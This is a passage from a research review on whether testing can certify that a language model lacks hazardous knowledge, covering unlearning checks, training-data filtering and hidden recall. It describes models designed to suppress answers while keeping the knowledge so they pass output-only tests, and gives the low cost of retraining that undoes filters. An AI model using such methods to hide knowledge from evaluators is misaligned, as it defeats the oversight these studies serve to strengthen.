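Researchers often judge an unlearned model by how closely it matches a never-taught one on the phrasings used in training. Yang and Yeung tested models that did well by this standard with new phrasings and found that they still held the facts. The models' loss was on average 2.82 nats below the level for facts never learned (confidence interval 2.48 to 3.16), so the right answer was typically about 17 times as probable as it would be if the facts had never been learned. Several of the unlearning methods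 had suppressed little more than the phrasings they trained on. A tester who used only those phrasings would have passed models that still held the knowledge.

Yang and Yeung then designed a better test, which they call a screen. For each fact f, it measures how far the candidate's loss has moved from that of the original model, before any of the invented facts were taught:

Δ(f) = L_candidate(f) − L_original(f)

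The screen calculates this for the four removed facts and for 16 other invented facts never shown to any model. The original model had no knowledge of either group, so a candidate that has lost the removed facts should perform similarly on both. If it performs significantly better on the removed facts, it retains some knowledge of them, and the screen rejects it. The screen uses only new phrasings and does not need a never-taught copy of the model, which a developer would rarely have.

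With only four comparison facts, the screen could not reject any candidate. Even the most lopsided result possible has a 1 in 70 chance of arising by luck, which is too likely to count as evidence when a tester checks up to 20 candidates at once. All 820 candidates therefore passed. With 16 comparison facts, that chance falls to 1 in 4,845, and the screen rejected 498 candidates. A reader who saw only that every model had passed the smaller version could easily have mistaken this result for good news.

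Yang and Yeung checked the full screen on phrasings they had not used before. It rejected the model that knew the facts in all 45 cells and accepted the never-taught copy in 44. Few tests of hazardous knowledge have error counts like these. But the screen tests only for signs of remaining knowledge, so a candidate can pass without being equivalent to a model that never learned the facts. Of the 322 candidates that passed, only 28 percent treated removed and unseen facts alike to within 0.93 nats.

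Yang and Yeung chose 0.93 nats because models retrained on the same data can differ by about that much. Even models that truly lack the knowledge therefore produce a range of results, which makes a pass mark difficult to set. The range was 2.92 nats wide in the least consistent family of models. The original certificate also limited damage to the model's other knowledge by fixed amounts, and only 3 of the 820 candidates met every requirement. The never-taught copy met them in only 1 of 45 cells, so the limits were evidently wrong. After Yang and Yeung reset the limits to match the never-taught copies, 38 candidates passed, in 15 cells. Of these, 29 came from the least consistent family, where the margin was widest. Only four passed when the narrowest margin was applied to every family. The new limits also require a never-taught copy for comparison.

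Finally, Yang and Yeung built models in which they suppressed the answers but left the knowledge intact. The screen alone accepted such a model in 28 of the 45 cells. Comparison with the never-taught copy caught most of these, but in 12 cells the model passed every test that relied on its outputs. Yang and Yeung do not treat this as a rate to expect elsewhere, because the cells come from a few related families. They say a tester would have to retrain the remaining models or look inside them to catch them.

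They therefore recommend the screen only for models that nobody has designed to beat it. A developer checking its own unlearning can usually be confident that its model meets this condition, but a regulator who can only prompt the finished model has to rely on the developer's assurance.

### Facts that follow from other facts

Invented facts are an easy case in one respect, because a model cannot infer them from other things it learns, as it can with many real facts. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has "forgotten" that Mount Fuji is a volcano. If the model still knows that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters, it can easily infer that Mount Fuji is a volcano.

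Wei and colleagues tested for this by collecting related facts that an unlearned model still affirmed and using a powerful language model to judge whether the removed fact followed from them. They found that the usual tests, which check only for the removed fact, tend to overestimate how well unlearning works. The removed fact could be inferred even from related facts that the unlearned model was unsure of.

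Ignorance is harder to recognize when a fact can be inferred from others. A model that never learned an invented fact should do about as badly on it as on other invented facts it has not seen, so its loss on those facts shows the tester what loss to expect. But a model may answer quite well about a fact it was never taught if that fact follows from others it knows. If a model still answers quite well after unlearning such a fact, the tester cannot tell whether it remembers the fact or has worked it out from knowledge it was supposed to keep.

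Yang and Yeung prove that a tester cannot always tell whether a model has the right level of ignorance. Two cases can produce identical measurements even though the remaining training data imply the removed fact in only one of them. The right level of ignorance differs between the two cases, but any procedure that relies only on those measurements must give the same verdict in both, so it will be wrong in at least one. More generally, under some technical assumptions, a tester without a model that was never taught the fact can reliably choose a properly unlearned model if and only if the measurements determine the right level of ignorance.

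TOFU, a widely used set of questions about fictitious authors, illustrates the problem. Its official comparison model was never trained on the tenth of the material that other models have to forget, yet its loss on that material is only about 0.5 to 2 nats, compared with about 8 on comparable new questions. Yang and Yeung's screen used the new questions as its standard and rejected every candidate in all three runs, because proper unlearning could not raise a model's loss to 8. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) also reports that a model trained without the removed TOFU material often answers questions about it correctly, including some whose answers seem hard to infer. It suggests that the removed and remaining examples are so similar that the model can work out the missing answers.

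Testers can at least find out whether a fact is easy to infer. Yang and Yeung invented facts that were progressively easier to infer. Without using a never-taught copy, they estimated how inferable each fact was, partly by giving the original model the supporting evidence and seeing how well it then answered. Their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true values. A tester could use such an estimate to recognise that the screen will not work, but it does not supply the missing standard.

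Much of biology can probably be partly inferred from general principles. To learn how a model ignorant of such facts would perform, evaluators would need one trained without the relevant documents, such as those that O'Brien and colleagues released. The comparison would show only whether the knowledge came from those documents, and a fact that the model has worked out is just as useful to someone seeking help with a weapon.

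Yang and Yeung qualify their results. Their models were tiny by current standards, each experimental cell had only four facts to remove, and the facts were artificial. The limits they find on testing apply to a tester who sees only outputs, has no comparison model that was never taught the facts, and must allow for any possible model. They leave open whether a tester could certify absence by examining a model's internals, knowing how the developer trained it, considering only certain unlearning methods, or choosing each question based on earlier answers.

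### Bounded error in other fields

Defenders of testing can reply that safety engineering rarely has proof either, and that people rely every day on results with a stated chance of error. Countries that sell cattle, for example, often have to show that their herds are free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) explains that absolute proof would require a perfect test on every animal. Authorities instead assume that the infection, if present, would affect at least a chosen small share of animals. They then test enough animals that they would be unlikely to miss an infection at that level.

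The European Union used to recognise member states as free of classical scrapie, a disease of sheep and goats. Since 2013 it has instead recognised states as having a "negligible risk" of the disease. *Evaluation of the application of the Czech Republic to be recognised as having a negligible risk of classical scrapie* explains that absolute proof of freedom is not possible. A certificate for a language model could likewise state an upper limit on the share of a subject that the model knows, and the chance that the model knows more.

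The simplest version of veterinary testing also assumes, usually wrongly, that the test is perfect and that all animals have the same chance of being infected and of being tested. But veterinarians can estimate how often a test misses an infected animal and how infection clusters within farms, and Meletis and colleagues describe methods that correct for both. Testers of language models seldom have the corresponding figures. Because infections spread, veterinarians can also reasonably assume that an infection, if present, will reach some minimum prevalence. Knowledge does not spread through a model in this way, and a model may contain one dangerous fact without containing related ones.

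Aviation shows a limit of this approach. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA note that life-critical systems are usually required to have a failure probability of about 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. This requirement allows a small probability of failure, but testing cannot show that a system meets it. If a system failed once in a billion ten-hour missions, a tester running one unit would wait more than a million years on average to see the first failure. With 10,000 units, the average wait would still be 114 years.

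Showing that a model knows at most 1 percent of the hazardous facts is far easier than showing that it knows none, and for some purposes that may be enough. It offers little reassurance if an attacker needs only a few particular facts. To rule those out, testers would have to ask about each one directly and know how often a model fails to give a fact it knows.

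## The view that absence has to come from the training data

Testers can only sample what a finished model knows. The developer also knows how it was trained, and on one view any claim that the model lacks a hazardous fact has to start there. If the training data never included documents containing the fact, the developer already has reason to expect a low test score, and the score only confirms this. If the model learned the fact and the developer later tried to remove it through unlearning, the low score is the only evidence that the removal worked.

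Deeb and Roger's definition of removal helps to show why this view is attractive. As before, Y is the answer to a question, such as the founding year of the World Health Organization, and θ stands for the model's weights. Let D be the training text. Training turns D into θ, and the only other ingredients are random choices that have nothing to do with the answer. A standard result in information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

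I(θ; Y) ≤ I(D; Y).

The weights cannot contain more information about the answer than the training text did. If the text contains no information about the founding year, neither do the weights, and no elicitation method can recover it. The text must exclude clues as well as the fact itself, since a model can infer some facts from others. The inequality also covers only closed-book knowledge, and a model with a search tool can pass on harmful information that is not in its weights, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out.

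### Models trained without the material

O'Brien and colleagues tested this view directly. They trained several models from scratch with the same architecture and the same amount of text, 500 billion tokens of general web pages followed by 50 billion tokens richer in scientific papers and examples of following instructions. The models differed only in which documents a filter had removed, so those documents should account for any difference in what the models knew.

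Both filters treated a document as suspect if it contained at least two of 6,178 listed keywords. The strict filter removed 8.42 percent of the roughly 410 million documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 percent in the final phase. The lighter filter differed only in the final phase, where its classifier reduced the share removed to 4.96 percent.

| Score in percent | No filter | Strict filter | Lighter filter |
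|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology questions, answer options left out | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| WMDP biology questions, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| MMLU (general academic knowledge) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

When the prompt left out the answer options, the strictly filtered model scored at the chance level of 25 percent. On multiple-choice questions, both filtered models scored well above chance, even though O'Brien and colleagues had dropped the questions that were easiest to guess. Their scores may reflect skill at eliminating options more than knowledge of biology. On general tests, the strict filter lowered the average score by only about half a point, and the lighter one raised it.

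The unfiltered model did not know much of the material either. If guessing gives 25 percent, its score of 36.3 percent means it knew only about 15 percent of the answers. With a limited budget, O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until the unfiltered one passed 50 percent on the full multiple-choice test. Popular open models of similar size scored up to 49.8 percent with the options left out. The experiment is encouraging because it shows that a filter can keep a weak model from learning a modest amount of biology, but it does not show the same for a strong one.

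O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filter had removed practice at taking tests instead of knowledge. They trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one further on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after screening out biology with their keyword list. Both models improved by about two percentage points on the WMDP questions, so the gap of almost ten points between them remained. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that the filtered model most likely did not know the subject. Using a test this way is easier than establishing absence from the test alone, because it only requires ruling out other explanations for a gap with a known cause.

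They do not expect filtering to work for every kind of unwanted behaviour. They examined models that other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found them only slightly more resistant to retraining than unfiltered models. They think this is because a precise scientific fact appears in a small share of documents, whereas a model can pick up a toxic style, or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, from almost any text. If this is right, filtering works best on factual knowledge, which is what a certificate of absence would cover.

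### How much retraining a filtered model withstands

A user who downloads an open-weight model can teach it what the filter left out. O'Brien and colleagues therefore retrained their models for up to 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of related text, taken from the dual-use papers that had supplied the filter's keywords. The longest retraining in the ten earlier studies they compared was 3,000 steps. They report that filtering resisted retraining more than ten times as well as the best safeguards added after training, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. Retraining on unrelated text did not restore the filtered biology knowledge.

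O'Brien and colleagues caution that anyone able to run 100 steps of retraining can almost certainly run several thousand, since the extra steps cost little. They expect collecting good text on a dangerous subject to be harder, because it takes money and expertise. They also consider their result a lower bound on the worst case, because another method might draw out more than theirs did. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the filter on one protein language model would take less than $100 of computing if the attacker already had suitable text.

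O'Brien and colleagues tried to make the ignorance more durable by having a language model rewrite dual-use papers to contain false biology, then adding the results to the final phase of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that text that resembled biology, even when wrong, helped the models exploit clues in the questions.

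Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with a simpler idea. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and filtered out the most medical fifth of their training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed text, making the model less likely to predict each next token. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted unseen papers as well as a model trained without any filter.

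For the largest model, with about one billion weights, filtering alone lasted for 0.10 million tokens, while filtering with suppression lasted for 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. For the smallest model, with 113 million weights, adding suppression made filtering last only three times as long. Suppression made the model somewhat worse at biology, the closest subject it was meant to retain, but barely affected its predictions of general text.

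The same experiments show that test scores are a poor guide to how well a model's ignorance withstands retraining. Glarou and Jaggi also applied RMU, the unlearning method of Li and colleagues, to the filtered models. Before any retraining, the largest of these did worse on medical questions than the suppressed model, so a tester would have judged it more ignorant. Yet it caught up with the unfiltered model after only 0.15 million tokens of retraining. One variant of suppression also looked far stronger than the standard version at the end of training, but nearly all of the extra effect vanished within the first few steps of retraining.

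Suppression weakens the original argument for absence, however, because the model trains on some of the removed documents in reverse. If one of them gives 1948 as the founding year of the World Health Organization, suppression pushes the model away from 1948. If the document had given 1949, suppression would have pushed the model away from that year instead. The weights therefore depend on the answer, which Deeb and Roger's definition forbids. A suppressed model may be harder to teach than a filtered one, but its developer can no longer say that it was never trained on the material.

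The absolute amounts are also tiny. Every method Glarou and Jaggi tried failed within the retraining they tested, and 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01 percent of what their largest model was trained on and far less than the 305 million tokens O'Brien and colleagues used. The two figures are hard to compare, since a model can probably get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary without learning the specific facts WMDP tests. Glarou and Jaggi do not claim that their results extend to larger models or to hazardous subjects.

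### Whether filtering works better on larger models

All of these language models are small by 2026 standards, so it matters whether filtering becomes more or less effective as models grow. Maiwald and colleagues studied this with protein language models, which learn by predicting hidden amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) in a sequence. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

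Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models was wider for larger models. Maiwald and colleagues report that Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found the same with language models of up to 1.8 billion weights.

Maiwald and colleagues attribute the wider gap to unfiltered models improving faster as they grow, but filtered models also improve with size. On one task, a set of predictions about viral proteins, the filtered models gained about 36 percent as much from the increase in size as the unfiltered ones did, with a confidence interval of 13 to 60 percent. On other proteins they gained 99 percent as much. A certificate of absence concerns how much a model knows, not how much more it would have known without the filter, and the larger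 filtered models knew more than the smaller ones.

Retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost performance at every model size. The computing cost rose steeply with size but stayed under $80 for the largest model. This excludes the cost of finding the data, though most protein data is public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is moderately effective but not durable, though they think the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models.

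Other results make that prospect less certain. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share of their original training data to recover, and they note that Rathi and Radford had found the opposite for text. Glarou and Jaggi's data is consistent with Rathi and Radford's finding. Filtering alone prevented recovery for 0.13 million tokens in their smallest model and 0.10 million in their largest, although the largest had trained on about nine times as much text. The effect of size may differ between proteins and text. Maiwald and colleagues also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some of the differences between sizes could be due to chance.

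One of their findings supports the view that absence comes from the training data. When they removed only some groups of viruses, the models got worse mainly on those groups. The models had evidently learned about each group mostly from its own proteins and inferred little from the others. Clues in the remaining data matter less when knowledge is this specific.

### Knowledge that gets past a filter

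In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, however, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) conclude that filtering training data may fail to stop a model from learning what its developers meant to exclude. They studied Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on genomes. Its developers had left out viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and the model's ordinary outputs on such viruses were poor. But probes trained on its internal states predicted some properties of the excluded viruses about as well as a model trained without the filter.

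If the signal is real, either the filter missed something or the model learned it from the remaining genetic data. Either way, the training data carried information about the excluded subject, contrary to what the argument for absence assumes. But there is reason to be careful with the result, because Wei, Che and colleagues used the ESM-2 family as their unfiltered comparison rather than an unfiltered version of Evo 2. According to Maiwald and colleagues, ESM-2 does relatively poorly on viral proteins, so matching it does not show strong performance.

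Wei, Che and colleagues also trained probes on Llama 3.1, a language model that had never trained on genetic sequences, to measure how well a probe performs when the model has no relevant knowledge. Those probes still reached about 57 to 65 percent of Evo 2's best scores, so Evo 2's knowledge can account for only part of its result. The predictions were also weak in absolute terms. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the study, puts one of the main correlations at about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 in its summary, far too low for reliable misuse. The study covers one model, Evo 2, which learns statistical patterns in sequences, not facts stated in words.

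One weakness of text filters is that they miss some relevant documents. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list caught about 98 percent of the relevant documents in a labelled test set. Most of those were scientific papers, or papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, articles and exams, so the list may do worse on forum posts or on text in other languages. The researchers did not measure the list's accuracy on the real training data because labelling enough of it would have been too much work.

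The filters removed about 34.5 million documents in the main phase of training. If, hypothetically, only 1 percent of those were truly relevant, even a 2 percent miss rate would have let through about 7,000 relevant documents. The strictly filtered model's score with the answer options left out suggests that it learned very little from whatever got through, but a stronger model might learn more from the same documents. Rathi and Radford recall that early language models sometimes acquired knowledge that was seemingly not in their training data.

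The test of the filter was also not fully independent of the filter itself. O'Brien and colleagues took their keywords from a collection of papers that Li and colleagues had assembled for WMDP, which included papers on which the WMDP questions were based. The filter therefore targeted the same topics as the test. If a dangerous topic was missing from the collection, the filter could have let it through and the test would not have revealed the gap. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge a similar problem in their work, where one classifier selected both the text to remove and some of the text for testing. They added outside medical tests to reduce this problem.

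Filtering also requires deciding what counts as hazardous text. Maiwald and colleagues could use an existing classification of viruses to decide which proteins to remove. Writing about biology has no such boundary, and O'Brien and colleagues say that they targeted WMDP's subject matter rather than trying to draw one. Their filters removed a good deal of plainly harmless text. Even the lighter one discarded a news story about oil prices during the Covid pandemic and an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short.

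For certification, removing too much text is safer than removing too little, but it discards useful training data, so developers have a reason to filter less. Rathi and Radford note that dangerous passages also appear in otherwise harmless documents, where a document-level filter has to keep or drop the whole document. They propose removing single words and phrases instead. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, this method more than doubled the retraining needed compared with filtering whole documents, to 0.23 million tokens.

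### What developers disclose about filtering

The strength of the argument from training data depends on how much a reader knows about that data. Rathi and Radford report that most leading developers do at least basic filtering for safety. O'Brien and colleagues looked at what several of them had published by 2025 and found that none described its filtering methods or explained how it had checked that the filtering worked.

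OpenAI has since given some detail about the training data for gpt-oss, the open-weight model that it tried to make as dangerous as possible before release. Wallace and colleagues report that the company reused its GPT-4o filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content, and cut several biology datasets by about half. To measure the effect of the cut, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not reduced in the same way. They first trained o4-mini to stop refusing, so that refusals would not distort the comparison.

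Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict, so halving the data had made no substantial difference. This is not very surprising, because a model can still learn a fact that appears half as often in its training data. The comparison also doesn't show what the reused filters caught. The researchers suggested, based on this result, that an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text. But the result doesn't support a claim that the model lacks hazardous knowledge, and OpenAI did not make that claim.

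In its announcement of Ergo, Amazon uses an argument from missing data to support a coding evaluation. The company keeps the data behind its own software tasks out of training, so it considers them the most objective measure of how the model will perform for customers. As with a filter, the reasoning is that the model cannot have learned what it never saw. Outsiders have to take Amazon's word that the data was excluded, though the stakes are much lower for a coding score than for a statement about weapons.

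Public disclosure rules help only a little. The European Union requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin (AIAL) grades these summaries. AIAL's *Amazon Nova 2* reports that the graders could not find a summary for that closed model. AIAL's *Nova 2 Lite* grades a summary that Amazon updated in July 2026, almost eight months after the model came out. Such a summary can show which sources a developer used, but not whether a particular fact appeared in them.

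Fuller disclosure also carries a risk, since a collection of everything a filter removed would be a convenient starting point for someone who wanted to put the knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code and models but withheld their dataset of filtered text as a precaution.

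## Whether a wrong answer shows that a fact is missing

Outsiders who cannot check what a developer filtered must judge a model mostly by its answers. But a model can store a fact and still fail to produce it, even if nobody trained it to refuse or hide anything. Researchers have measured how often this happens with ordinary facts, and the rate varies so much between models that how strongly a wrong answer indicates a missing fact depends on the model. Right answers can also mislead, because a model can often pick the right multiple-choice option without knowing the fact.

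### Ranking answers instead of marking one

A model's reply to a question depends on the wording of the question and on how software picks the words of the reply. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore measured knowledge by how a model ranks many candidate answers. They pair every right answer to a question with every plausible wrong one and give each answer a score. Their measure, K, is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

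K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right-wrong pairs)

If K is 1, every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, which Gekhman and colleagues treat as full knowledge of the fact. Random scores would give an average K of about one half.

K depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens. A tester can calculate how likely the model is to write a given answer, or how likely it is to judge that answer correct when shown it. Internal scores come from a probe, which reads the model's internal states while the model processes the question and a candidate answer. If a probe gives a higher K than any external score, the model has hidden knowledge.

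Their worked example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The example has two right answers and four wrong ones, which make eight pairs. Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, produced these scores:

| Candidate | Right? | Probability of writing it | Same, corrected for length | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
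|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Someone who asked the question would get "BMW" about three times in four. Ranking the answers by how likely the model is to write them puts "Volvo" above three of the four wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K is 3/8. When the model has to verify each candidate, "Volvo Buses" ranks above three wrong answers and "Volvo" above two, so K is 5/8. ("Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group", and a tie does not count.) The probe ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones, so K is 8/8. But K measures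 only the order of the answers, and the probe gives even "Volvo Buses" a score of only 0.465, which means it rates that answer as slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

The full study covered three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights and about 1,700 questions. Each question asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author, which are all hard to guess. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model and had another language model mark them. In 64 percent of cases the reference answer was not among the samples, so they added it to the candidates. They trained the probe on separate questions that the model answered correctly, because otherwise the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knew a subject instead of which answer was right.

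The probe gave a higher K than the best external score for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40 percent, so an external K of 0.5 would correspond to an internal K of 0.7. The average gap was 57 percent for Gemma but only 14 percent for Llama 3 8B, a model of similar size. A tester who applied the same correction to both models would be badly wrong about at least one.

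On 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9 percent of all questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one although the model had never generated it. The figure falls to 7.2 percent if we count only questions where no correct version of the answer appeared and its probability was below 1 percent. That is roughly an eighth of the questions on which all 1,000 answers were wrong. In most of the other cases the model may have lacked the fact, though a better probe might have found the fact in more of them.

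The gap also appears in ordinary accuracy. The models' standard answers were 21.2 percent accurate. Accuracy rose to 23.7 percent when the probe chose among the 1,000 samples, and to 32.0 percent when the candidates always included the true answer. The models could apparently identify many correct answers that they almost never generated.

### How much of the gap is real

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is visible in a model's output probabilities. They asked a model with 0.6 billion weights whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. The model answered yes every time and scored 50 percent, because half of the conclusions did follow.

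They then compared the probabilities that the model gave to "yes" and "no". In about 89 percent of pairs, the relative probability of "yes" was higher for the valid conclusion than for the invalid one. A probe ranked the valid conclusion higher in 96 percent of pairs. The model's bias towards "yes" was so strong that these differences in probability never changed its answer. Correcting for the bias with a single number raised accuracy to 81 percent. In a model with 8 billion weights, the probe ranked conclusions less than one percentage point better than the output probabilities did.

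This explanation does not account for the 40 percent gap, because K depends only on the order of the answers to a question, and shifting all their scores equally leaves that order unchanged. Another of their findings is more of a problem for it. When models wrote conclusions in their own words, ten visible features of the text, such as length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did.

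A probe may therefore partly learn what right answers look like. In the study by Gekhman and colleagues, the right answers used for training matched the reference wording exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled with more randomness than usual. The probe could have learned differences in style as well as truth, and comparing the probe with output probabilities does not rule this out. Villuri and colleagues studied logic puzzles and mazes, not stored facts, so their results do not show how much of the gap these differences explain.

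Even without a probe, K was higher when measured by asking the model to verify answers than by its probability of writing them, again for every model and type of question. A tester who only collects written answers will therefore miss some knowledge that the model would show if asked to check answers.

### Encoded but not recalled

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated storage from recall without looking inside the models, so they could also study closed ones. They tested each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in two ways.

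The test for encoding gave the model the text that comes before the fact on its Wikipedia page, typically about 100 words, stopping just before the answer. The model then had to either continue the sentence or answer a question about it. This resembles the setting in which the model probably learned the fact. The test for knowledge consisted of four questions without the passage. For the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, two questions would ask where the gig took place and two would ask which band played its first gig there.

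The model answered each question eight times and passed if more than half of the answers that could be marked were right. Calderon and colleagues then defined their terms as follows:

- A model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tests.
- A model knows a fact if it passes all four ordinary questions.

A model therefore encodes a fact if at least one context brings it out, and knows the fact only if every context does. A wrong answer to an ordinary question shows that the model does not know the fact in this sense, but the model may still encode it. Certifying that the fact is absent means claiming that no context would bring it out. Even if a model fails both encoding tests, that does not establish this claim, and Calderon and colleagues accept that their tests may miss encoded facts.

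A study of more than four million responses from 13 models found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33 percent without thinking, meaning without first writing out intermediate text. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that they had encoded but did not know directly. Even with thinking, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 failed to recall 11 to 12 percent.

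These figures give a rough idea of how often a wrong answer means that a fact is missing. GPT-5.2 had encoded more than 70 percent of the facts that it could not recall even with thinking, so a wrong answer from it is more likely to be a failure of recall than a sign that the fact is missing. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion weights, failed to encode 85 percent of all the facts tested, so most of its errors probably do reflect missing knowledge. The largest Gemma 3, with 27 billion weights, failed to encode 23 percent.

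On this evidence, test scores indicate missing knowledge more reliably in small models than in frontier ones. This helps certification because the models developers built to lack hazardous knowledge are small. But the models that Gekhman and colleagues studied were also small, and some of those models' errors were evidently failures to recall facts they had learned.

The direction of the question also made a difference. GPT-5 passed the direct questions for 82.9 percent of the facts it had encoded, but the reversed ones for only 74 percent. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, so the models could recognise answers they failed to produce. Rewording a question made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. It may matter after unlearning, however, since Yang and Yeung found that models which had apparently forgotten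 invented facts still recalled them when the questions were reworded.

Calderon and colleagues offer another interpretation of hidden knowledge. A fact that seems accessible only through a model's internal states may be one that the model can recall in the right context. If so, testers could elicit it with the right prompt and would not need the weights. They would still have to find that prompt, so under either interpretation a wrong answer cannot show that the fact is missing.

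### What brings facts back

Experiments that switch a model's thinking on and off support the idea that recall depends on context. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 100 answers to each question from three models, with thinking on and with it off. The models found a right answer to more of the questions with thinking on, regardless of the number of samples. For one model on one test, the share of questions with a right answer nearly doubled.

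Most of the questions required only one fact, and the researchers found no evidence that thinking helped more with complex questions, so they concluded that the improvement came mainly from better recall. Part of the improvement came from extra computation. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 20.6 percent on one test without thinking, and 26.2 percent when the researchers replaced its reasoning with a meaningless phrase repeated many times. Recalling related facts accounted for most of the rest, but when a model invented some of those facts, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

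A tester who runs a model in its standard thinking mode may still underestimate the factual knowledge it holds. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that, by default, reasoning models do not recall facts as well as they can, and that further training can improve their recall.

A very small hint can be enough to get the right answer from a model that had answered wrongly. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. They left out one-token answers, which the hint would have given away in full. On English questions, the hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, and the share was still 40 to 50 percent in models with 70 and 72 billion weights. Giving a random token instead lowered accuracy.

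A hint also reveals part of the answer. Someone who has never learned who wrote a book may guess the author from the first few letters of the name, so Sok and colleagues do not treat a corrected error as proof that the model had encoded the fact. But they found that the models could solve most of these questions by reasoning, without the hint. The hint also worked better when the right token was already a likely choice. It corrected about two thirds of errors when that token ranked second to fifth, but fewer than a third when it ranked below the top thousand.

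The encoding tests raise the same difficulty, because 100 words of context can narrow down the possible answers. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that a model could guess from the passage. They also switched thinking off for these tests to make it harder for models to work out answers they had not stored. Even so, models may have correctly guessed some of the facts counted as encoded.

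### Right answers without knowledge

Multiple-choice tests can make an ignorant model look knowledgeable, since always choosing the longest option scores 46 percent on WMDP's biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues gave three language models the answer options without the questions, and the models scored 54.7, 51.4 and 50.1 percent. Leaked answers are unlikely to be the main reason, because WMDP came out in March 2024 and the highest scorer reportedly had no training data from after December 2023. All three models chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 180 expected if their successes had been independent, so they were probably relying on many of the same clues.

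O'Brien and colleagues built two stricter sets of questions in response. One drops the 405 questions and keeps the other 868 in multiple-choice form. The other uses the format that leaves the options out of the prompt. This format does not work for questions that refer to the options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer, so they removed 197 questions and kept 1,076.

They also reported how their own models did on the multiple-choice questions that they dropped and on those that they kept:

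| Score in percent | All 1,273 questions | The 405 dropped | The 868 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strict filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Lighter filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

The strict filter lowered the score by about 24 percentage points on the dropped questions but by less than 9 on the 868 that were kept. If the dropped questions had tested only the ability to spot clues, removing biology from the training data should have made little difference to them. One explanation is that a model with some knowledge of biology can pick out the one true statement among the options without seeing the question. In that case, the 868-question set excludes some questions that test real knowledge, and may understate what a model knows.

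The set without options can also give too low a score. It relies on length-corrected probability, which produced the lowest K in the Volvo example. Gekhman and colleagues found that, in every comparison, asking a model to verify answers revealed more knowledge than this measure did. A model could therefore score at chance on the 1,076 questions and still recognise some of the right answers.

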